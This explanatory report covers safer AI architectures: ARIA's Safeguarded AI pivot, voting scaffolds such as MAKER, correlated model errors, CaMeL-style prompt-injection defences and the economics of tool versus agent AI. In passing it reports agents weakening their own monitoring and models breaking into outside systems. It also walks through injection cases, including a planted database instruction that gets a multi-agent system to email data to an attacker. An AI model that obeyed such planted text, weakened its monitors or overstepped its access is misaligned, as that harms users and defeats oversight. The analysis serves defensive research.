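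By April 2025, nine British teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning work, ARIA offered a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It had already paid a few teams to develop proposals.

ARIA never awarded the grant and put the £18 million into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected nobody.

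ARIA then cancelled the second round of trials in physical industries but let the existing projects finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the trials had assumed that developers might not make dangerous dual-use systems openly available, and progress in AI had disproved this. The programme's new focus became cybersecurity.

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has "become less likely" and that the programme will work on society's resilience instead. It also lists as an open question how far frontier models can be trusted, because how much they can help with proofs and models depends partly on how reliable and well aligned they are.

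### Feasibility, timing and politics

These decisions are weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work. ARIA stopped the machine-learning work because it expected others to supply the abilities, not because it had built a gatekeeper that failed. The mathematical achievements of 2026 have largely confirmed that expectation for proofs, but they are weaker evidence about world models, where the hardest criticisms apply. The cancelled work would have tested those criticisms by training a controller with proved safety limits and comparing it with existing ones, so the main question about feasibility remains open.

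The evidence about timing is stronger. The programme's plan allowed up to 15 years of research but had to change within two, because general AI advanced faster than the programme's director expected. Dickson had predicted that by the time AI could help with modelling, it would already be too dangerous for the help to matter. The programme's history shows that powerful general systems arrived before the gatekeepers meant to contain them, though this doesn't prove him right.

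The political difficulty would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. A gatekeeper protects the grid whose operator installs it, but it has no effect on a copy of a powerful model that someone downloads and runs without one. Ammann's view that consensus has become less likely is her own judgement rather than a measurement, though it carries some weight because she had been one of the approach's main defenders. Her view is not a reason for a single grid operator to reject a gatekeeper, since that operator doesn't need other countries to agree.

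By late November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call for further proposals, a separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. A team led by the start-up HASH had also interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. In its account of the programme at that time, ARIA did not report any AI controller running a real grid or supply chain under a proved limit on harm.

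In November 2025, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now use. A firewall's specification concerns digital messages, so its proof needs only a small world model, mainly of the hardware and of what an attacker can do. Such a firewall could protect a power grid from intruders long before anyone could prove that an AI system is safe to run the grid.

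## Scaffolded designs: small checked steps and shared errors

Proving that an AI system can safely run a power grid requires a mathematical model of the grid. The designers of a scaffold can do without one, and instead put the decisions that matter most for safety into code that other engineers can read and test.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that reliability comes more from this surrounding structure than from the model. The chapter's example is a diagnosis system for a fleet of electric service vehicles. When a battery overheats, a generative model suggests a cause and a response. Code checks that each proposed command has the right format and stays within set limits, then runs a simulation. If the simulated risk is too high, the system may reduce the vehicle's power, which an operator can reverse. If any check fails, the system leaves the vehicle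 alone and alerts a person. Even if the model reasons badly, it can only act on a vehicle through a short list of actions that engineers wrote in advance.

Nowaczyk gives no measurements for this system, so the example only illustrates the argument. In such a design, the code limits the effects of a wrong answer. Small steps can also make wrong answers rarer, because the code can run the same step several times and compare the answers.

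### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A language model that writes out the whole solution on its own usually succeeds with up to five or six discs and almost always fails with more, because a single wrong move spoils the rest of the solution.

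Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and returns the next move and the new position. The code discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It counts each remaining reply as a vote and makes more calls until one answer has k more votes than any other.

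Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The right answer then wins the vote with probability:

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If the model is right 99% of the time, the results for the 20-disc puzzle are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
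| 1 | 10⁻² | about 10,500 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 107 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 requires a third more calls and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. With k = 5, a task of a billion steps would have a 90% chance of finishing without an error.

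These savings depend on keeping the steps small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model that was right 99% of the time on each move would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts. The code would have to request a huge number of replies before enough of them matched, and the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much by the paper's formula.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models erred on a sample of moves. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini because its expected total cost was the lowest of the commercial models, by thousands of dollars. The downloadable gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less dependable.

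With k = 3, gpt-4.1-mini solved the puzzle without error. The run took at least 3.1 million calls, though a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this because they wanted to test whether a process built from language models could keep working correctly for so long.

The run is weaker evidence about very low failure rates than its length suggests. The model erred on the order of once in 1,000 replies, so the formula predicts one wrong step in a billion after voting. By the 3/T rule, a million correct steps show only that the rate is below about three in a million. Any lower estimate depends on the formula's assumptions holding at every step.

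### Where voting breaks down

Every prompt in MAKER told the models how to solve the puzzle. They were to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise unless they had just moved it, in which case they were to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested the models' ability to carry out a plan rather than devise one.

In a smaller experiment, models also proposed ways to break up multiplication problems and voted on the proposals. They solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has one right answer, so the code can easily tell when two replies agree. Agreement is harder to detect in replies to a customer complaint, because two good ones might not share a sentence.

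Voting also requires the right answer to be the model's most likely answer at every step. Suppose that at one step the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer then wins the vote only 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10, so asking more often makes the result worse. In a task with a million steps, one such step would probably make the whole task fail.

One step in the full run needed 18 votes. In some replies, the model had read the list of discs on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disc 14 to be on top instead of disc 2. Two of the wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described different positions after it, so the code counted their votes separately. The right answer eventually won. A few lines of code to check whether each move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers without a vote.

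Discarding suspect replies helps because errors often come with visible signs, such as unusual length. Once replies exceeded about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Chance alone would have produced one or two such steps, but they found many more when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies removed only some of these shared errors.

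### The arithmetic of common causes

A scaffold's safety often depends on several checks that are unlikely to fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail in the same use once in 10⁸. Now suppose that a share c of each safeguard's failures has a common cause that disables both. If q is the failure rate of each safeguard, the chance that both fail is:

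c × q + ((1 − c) × q)²

If q is 10⁻⁴ and c is one tenth, the result is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times worse than if the failures were independent. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it, although the calculation for independent failures would give 10⁻¹².

To bring the common-cause term down to 10⁻⁸, the designers would have to ensure that at most one failure in 10,000 has a common cause. By the 3/T rule, confirming this would require observing about 30,000 failures of one safeguard without a joint failure, which would take about 300 million uses. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace such evidence.

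### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence predates language models. Some engineers had hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the outputs are put to a vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

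Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Students from different universities still made the same mistakes. Several forgot, for example, that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied only one problem and that voting might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted.

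AI has made extra versions easy to produce, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the initial tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
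| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from different companies.

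Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That drop overstates the benefit for a careful developer, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes one bad program. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173. A vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

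Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used far more problems. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

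No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, while its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The models' failures also coincided more on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed than on ordinary ones. This is a problem for a safeguard against catastrophe, which has to work in such unusual conditions. The study did not include the largest models of its day, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but there is some evidence that the remaining mistakes will be more alike.

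That evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did pairs of accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

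Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. A grader passes a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A scaffold that uses a second model as its checker will therefore tend to miss errors the two models share, and the checker will look dependable because it catches other errors.

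Knight and Leveson suggested copying hardware engineers, who look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. If the household scaffold that pays invoices asks three models whether an invoice looks genuine, the models share a cause of failure because they all read the same forged page. Comparing the account number with last month's payment removes that cause, since the forger cannot change the earlier record. Giving the checks different information can therefore prevent more shared errors than using different models.

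### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Prompt injection is a shared cause of error that someone creates on purpose. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, every model that reads it is exposed to them, no matter how many models vote.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents such text from choosing an agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts:

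- A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the contents of emails or web pages. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
- A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program asks for, such as a name or an amount. It has no access to tools.
- An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks these records against security policies before using a tool.

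Suppose a householder asks an assistant to pay this month's plumbing bill. The program finds the plumber's email, has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, and sends the payment. An attacker has added a line to the email telling the assistant to forward the householder's bank statements. That line may affect the quarantined model's output, but the model can only return a value, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

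The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning a different account number. The program would then follow the planned steps exactly and pay a thief. Only a policy can prevent this, such as a rule against paying any account whose number came from an email. The householder would then have to supply the number some other way.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL with its policies switched on and off. In one group of tests, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded with the policies off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

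### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Adding CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no security policies, so the loss came only from separating the plan from the data.

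*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test software, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences.

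Most of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and then decide how to use it. CaMeL's planning model must write code to handle that output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format. Some tasks can't be planned this way because the next step depends on a document's contents.

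How much this matters depends on the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that careful planning in advance was enough for many benchmark tasks. However, benchmarks may overstate how well such designs work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Agents using defences that did well on an older benchmark completed far fewer of these tasks.

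The restriction seems to hamper stronger models less, and newer designs may also reduce its effect on performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes one such design, RANDORI, which blocked nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

### Protected parts in an unprotected whole

CaMeL's protection can disappear when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a coworker.

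The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both ignored the instruction. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the planted instruction as a command and emailed the data to the attacker.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction containing material from a tool. This lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

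In tests with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without protection, so we can't tell from a perfect test record whether a system blocks such attacks by design or a model happened to resist the ones in the test. Even with no successes in 949 attacks, the true success rate for each model could be as high as 0.4%, so the case for multi-CaMeL has to rest on its structure.

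### When the model inside can plan

CaMeL treats outside text as hostile but trusts its planning model. If training had given that model harmful aims, it could write a harmful step into the program, and the interpreter would run that step unless a policy forbade it.

The design still has an advantage over an ordinary agent, because the whole plan exists as a readable program before any of it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in CaMeLoT, which translates the program into a map of every order in which its steps could run. It checks the map against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries again. The map includes some paths that could never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject safe plans. Repeated attempts also give a capable planner more chances to find a harmful plan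 that the rules don't cover.

A planner can undo the protection even when it isn't malicious. One test in *The LLMbda Calculus* required an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model could not see the file, so it wrote a program that worked like an ordinary agent inside the scaffold, going through the instructions one at a time and calling whichever tool each one named. With the policies off, anyone who could edit the file could choose the agent's actions.

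Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of security would arguably allow this program, because it lets untrusted data choose among branches already in the plan, and this plan had a branch for every tool. A formal guarantee can therefore hold even when it no longer provides any protection.

Meyerson and colleagues expect small steps to make AI safer, because each call receives little information, has one narrow purpose and can use a weaker model. This is convincing for the Towers of Hanoi, where a call receives a list of discs and returns a move, but less so for work in which each step needs a strong model and a lot of context. They also argue that independent calls have less opportunity to collude, but copies of one model can act alike without communicating, because they share the same training and input. If a model would choose a harmful answer 90% of the time in some recognisable situation,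 a vote with k = 3 would choose it 99.9% of the time.

Designers can avoid relying on the model to behave well by working out the worst the code would do if every reply were hostile. In the household scaffold, three matching hostile replies could make the code pay a forged invoice. If the code also caps the amount and pays only accounts on a list that the models cannot edit, the worst result is a limited wrong payment to a known payee. As in the Simplex design, the safety argument then doesn't depend on the capable component.

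That argument holds only if the model cannot tamper with the code, which designers cannot assume after OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. It also holds only when the harm comes from an action that code can recognise. If the scaffold produces medical advice or a bridge design, the code can check the format and perhaps some of the calculations. People or other models still have to judge whether the advice or design is sound, and those models may share the first model's mistakes.

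## What the alternatives cost in capability, and the pressure to build agents

A safer design can be less useful to its user in four ways. It may be unable to attempt some tasks, succeed less often at the rest, cost more or arrive later, and require people to spend time acting on its outputs.

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, and each one an AI system handles correctly saves £5 of clerical work. A general agent attempts them all and gets 90% right, saving £4,500. A scaffold can attempt only 900 and gets 80% of those right. Its extra model calls cost 20p per attempt, and a clerk spends a minute, worth 40p, releasing each correct payment. Compared with using the agent, the firm loses £450 on the invoices the scaffold cannot attempt, £450 on its lower success rate, £180 on model calls and £288 on the clerk's time. The capability cost is £1,368 a month, about 30% of what the agent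 would have saved.

Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured all four costs for any of the real designs.

| Design | Tasks it cannot do | Success on the rest | Extra money or delay | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Anything outside its field | Better or worse than a general model, depending on the field | Often cheap to run, but each task needs its own system | Someone must act on each output; no measurement |
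| Non-agentic predictor | Any action | No measurement | More computing per answer; no measurement | Someone must act on each answer; no measurement |
| Verified limits and a fallback controller | Anything outside the limits | In one drone simulation, the capable controller kept control over 96% of the time | About 20 person-years for seL4's proof, before AI could help | About four months for seL4's specification |
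| Gatekeeper with a world model | Work that nobody can model | No measurement | Years of research; no measurement for a finished system | Experts must audit the model; no measurement |
| Scaffold | Work that nobody can plan in advance | 13 to 22 percentage points lower with CaMeL | About three model calls per step in MAKER's million-step run | Engineers must write the code and policies; no measurement |

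Extra computing does not always improve accuracy much. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which medical agent systems were modestly more accurate than language models alone, but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what a whole economy would give up by avoiding agents. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and firms can create more agents by buying more computers.

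Output (Y) depends on capital (K), technology (A) and labour. With H human workers, N agents, and each agent doing the work of ω people, the two economies produce:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

The population grows by less than 1% a year, which limits labour in Tool World. In Agent World, the number of agents can grow as fast as firms add computing power. Technology improves through research, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. An AI tool makes a human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while an agent does the work of one to 20 researchers.

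Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, choosing the uncertain values at random within set ranges. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% in an economy without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

A few simulations with explosive growth raise these averages. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6%, and after 20 years at that rate, its economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations.

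The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, and Sytsma tried values for this that differ by a factor of a thousand. The share of output that society invests in computers and the productivity of agents as researchers also matter a great deal. There is no direct evidence for the figures about agents. The largest gains appeared only when agents made up at least 90% of researchers, and agents added little when they made up less than a quarter.

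Much of the gap follows from Sytsma's assumptions that population holds back Tool World and that agents in Agent World can replace people in every job. If agents and people instead needed each other's help, a shortage of people would slow Agent World too.

Above all, the model assumes that developers have made agents safe and that no agent causes large-scale harm. It also leaves out mass unemployment, political resistance and rivalry between countries.

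Sytsma therefore calculated how large the benefits outside the model, such as safety, would have to be for Tool World to be the better choice. If only growth up to 2045 is counted, they would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of 2025 output. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the explosive simulations. Counting later growth as well raises the range to 2.4 to 7.7 years.

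If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of output, a rough calculation from the first range suggests that an economy of tools would be worth choosing if it made that catastrophe at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points less likely. But if the catastrophe would cost $300 billion, even avoiding it with certainty would not justify the choice, because 1.2 years of output for the United States is about $32 trillion, roughly a hundred times as much.

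The case for keeping agents out of an entire economy therefore depends on the risk of disasters far larger than a plane crash or a chemical leak. A single operator gives up much less, since an airline that rejects an agent for its flight controls can still use one for its bookings. Scaffolds and gatekeepers let AI systems act within limits, so an economy that used them everywhere should also give up less than Tool World does.

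### Why tools tend to become agents

Under the Tool AI proposals, an AI system would give advice and a person would decide whether to act on it. The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable because agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

Agents are more useful because people generally want a result, and advice is only a step towards it. A driver who asks for a route wants to be at the destination. Waiting for a person also limits how fast the work can go. If a person's part takes a share h of the original time, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

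1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

As AI gets faster, a company gains more by removing human review. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is review. If AI does the other nine hours' work 90 times faster, the job takes 66 minutes, about a ninth of the original time. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than ten times faster if the review stays. Removing the reviewer would cut the time from 66 minutes to six.

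People may also stop adding anything to the quality of the work. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that a system that chooses its own data and computations becomes better even at answering questions. Suppose a system has to find a boundary somewhere among 1,000 positions on a line, and each test shows which side of the boundary a position is on. If it learns from randomly chosen positions, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it picks the middle of the remaining range each time, it needs about ten. Similarly, a network can spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem, and a Go program can look for positions that no human game contains. AlphaGo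 first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

An agent can also choose to only give advice. Gwern concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan may well include using the AI as an agent, because the AI is one of the most effective resources available. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

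### Reasons the pressure may be weaker

Most of the choices in Gwern's second argument take place inside a computer. A program that decides which photographs a person should label next learns faster without gaining access to a bank account. AlphaGo improved by acting only on a simulated board. A developer can therefore get much of the gain in intelligence without letting the system act in the outside world. This reply applies less to the non-agentic predictor, because the predictor's training must not reward it for the effects of its answers.

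The claim that an agent can always behave like a tool applies to the best possible agent. When catastrophic failure is the main concern, the options an agent has beyond a tool's are the hazard. The Claude models that broke into outside systems could have done nothing, but they misjudged what environment they were in.

Much scientific work also needs no autonomy, as AlphaFold shows. Sytsma cites the physicist Max Tegmark's view that controllable tools could bring transformative advances in health care and other fields. But with tools, people still have to run the experiments, and most of Agent World's advantage in Sytsma's model comes from removing such limits.

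Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes may slow the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Law can at least change how strong that pressure is. Suppose an agent would earn a company £10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £20 billion of harm. The expected harm is £20 million a year, so if the law made the company pay for all the harm, it would choose the tool.

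Aguirre's proposal for strict liability relies on this effect, but the effect weakens as the possible disaster grows. If the company owns only £2 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected payment is £2 million a year and the agent is still more profitable. For the largest harms, a government would have to require insurance or restrict the agent directly.

### Whether general models now beat specialised systems

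Companies would have a commercial reason to use specialised systems if these performed better than general ones. In recent comparisons, which type performs better varies by field.

General models have caught up fastest in mathematics. PutnamBench is a set of 672 university competition problems that a system must prove in Lean. In the January 2026 rankings, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the best specialised system had solved 668, while GPT-5, a general model limited to ten tool calls, had solved 28. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report in *h1* that GPT-5.5 had solved 670 by October. They gave the model a few Lean tools, a simple loop that returned errors and let it continue, and a far larger budget than GPT-5 had.

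Better models and bigger budgets explain part of that jump, but Moalla and colleagues also made closer comparisons. With the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, their loop solved 598 problems at about $1.08 each, while a more elaborate system that assigns separate agents to different parts of a proof solved 597 at about $1.47 each. On 100 advanced algebra problems, the same general-purpose model solved 43, while Leanstral 1.5, a specialised prover, had solved 34.

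These results are stronger evidence for general models than for free-acting agents. The model edits a proof file, and a separate program checks whether the proof is valid, so a wrong step wastes money but does no other harm. Developers can get this performance from a general model inside a scaffold.

In medicine, a June 2026 study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 doctors judged the answers to 100 real ones. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction, while Oermann stood by the study. Another study from the same month contradicts Oermann's.

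*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 doctors compared answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%. OpenEvidence also did better than the Google and Anthropic models.

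However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company ran the survey. Only about 1% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence still led on questions from an independent benchmark, but by a smaller margin. Neither study shows which kind of system is better for patients.

Results on medical images are also mixed. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude did better than specialised models on new photographs of wounds. MedGemma, a medical model, did no better on those photographs than Gemma 3, the general model in the same family. But *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did better than much larger general models on other medical images. Its smallest version needed 500 times less computing than the most expensive model in the comparison.

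Specialised systems still predict protein structures much better than general models do. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four general models to write out the positions of a protein's atoms without using other software. They scored each predicted structure from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the real one.

| System | Average score across three sets of proteins |
|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.14 to 0.15 |
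| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| ESMFold, a specialised model | 0.75 to 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues also trained a general model on protein tasks and connected it to a specialised structure predictor. The combination nearly matched ESMFold on two of the three sets, but the training lowered the general model's score on a test of broad knowledge from 77% to 70%.

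General models do better when the answer is a description. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 the sequences of 45 proteins, and it correctly named at least one family of protein parts for 39 of them. They did not test specialised tools, and the general models were as confident when wrong as when right. They also cite a separate test of ranking protein variants, in which the best general model beat most predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised one.

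Specialised models can also be much cheaper. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), their computing cost was negligible compared with that of language-model agents doing similar design work.

In robotics, the best arrangement seems to be a general model supervising a controller that developers have already trained for the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that general models could complete real tasks this way, but mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. Newer models were improving quickly. *Robot-Use Agents* warns that such agents respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical work.

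Some evidence from medicine also supports combining general and specialised models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the combination did better on three clinical tasks than either kind alone.

General models have done best on text-based work whose results a program can check, while specialised systems still lead on tasks whose output is a set of atomic positions or joint movements. A narrow tool may therefore lose no performance on its own task. But a user who wants the benefits of both kinds of system will connect the tool to a general model, which recreates the loop in which a collection of tools behaves like an agent.

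### Delay and competition

People can die while a safer design is being developed, even if, as Aguirre argues, humanity as a whole can wait for the benefits of AI. If a medical system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and its developer spends two more years making it safer, 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. The delay can be expected to save more lives than it loses only if the extra work cuts more than 0.2 percentage points from the probability of an accident that would kill a million people.

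Sytsma's model also estimates the value of agents gaining the ability to copy themselves one year earlier. In the median simulation, this was worth about 60% of a year's output, with most results between 20% and 380%. At the median rate, a two-year delay would mean losing about 1.2 years of output, which equals the smallest safety benefit that would justify Tool World. The estimate assumes that the agents turn out to be safe, so it leaves out the value of what a developer might learn or fix during the delay.

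Adopting agents gradually would bring little of the growth in Sytsma's model, where the large gains come only when agents do nearly all the research. Sytsma cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman which found that adopting a risky technology slowly can be the best policy, because people learn about its dangers as they go. But slow adoption teaches people mostly about common failures, and catastrophic ones may be far too rare to appear.

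Competition makes delay harder to defend, because a cautious developer may fear that a rival will release a more dangerous agent in the meantime. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that people will build agents anyway, and that those agents will be more dangerous if better planning tools are available when they arrive. It therefore suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on language models that plan.

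The argument from competition is valid only under a specific condition. Let R be the chance that the rival's agent causes a catastrophe, and let r be the chance that the cautious developer's agent does. The rival releases its agent with probability q₀ if the developer waits, and with probability q₁ if the developer goes ahead. When the risks are small, going ahead lowers the total risk only if:

r < (q₀ − q₁) × R

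Suppose the rival's agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer's release would lower the chance of the rival's release from 80% to 60%. Releasing then reduces the overall risk only if the developer's agent has less than a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes it more than five times safer than the rival's. If the rival would release its agent regardless, the developer's release only adds a second danger. If the developer's release makes the rival hurry, and so more likely to release its own agent, no agent is safe enough to justify the release on these grounds.

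The rival can reason the same way. Each company then treats the other's haste as fixed, although its own haste helps to cause it. Critics can fairly say that this reasoning sustains the race it describes. A developer that believes everyone else will go ahead also has little reason to seek an agreement, which makes the others more likely to go ahead.
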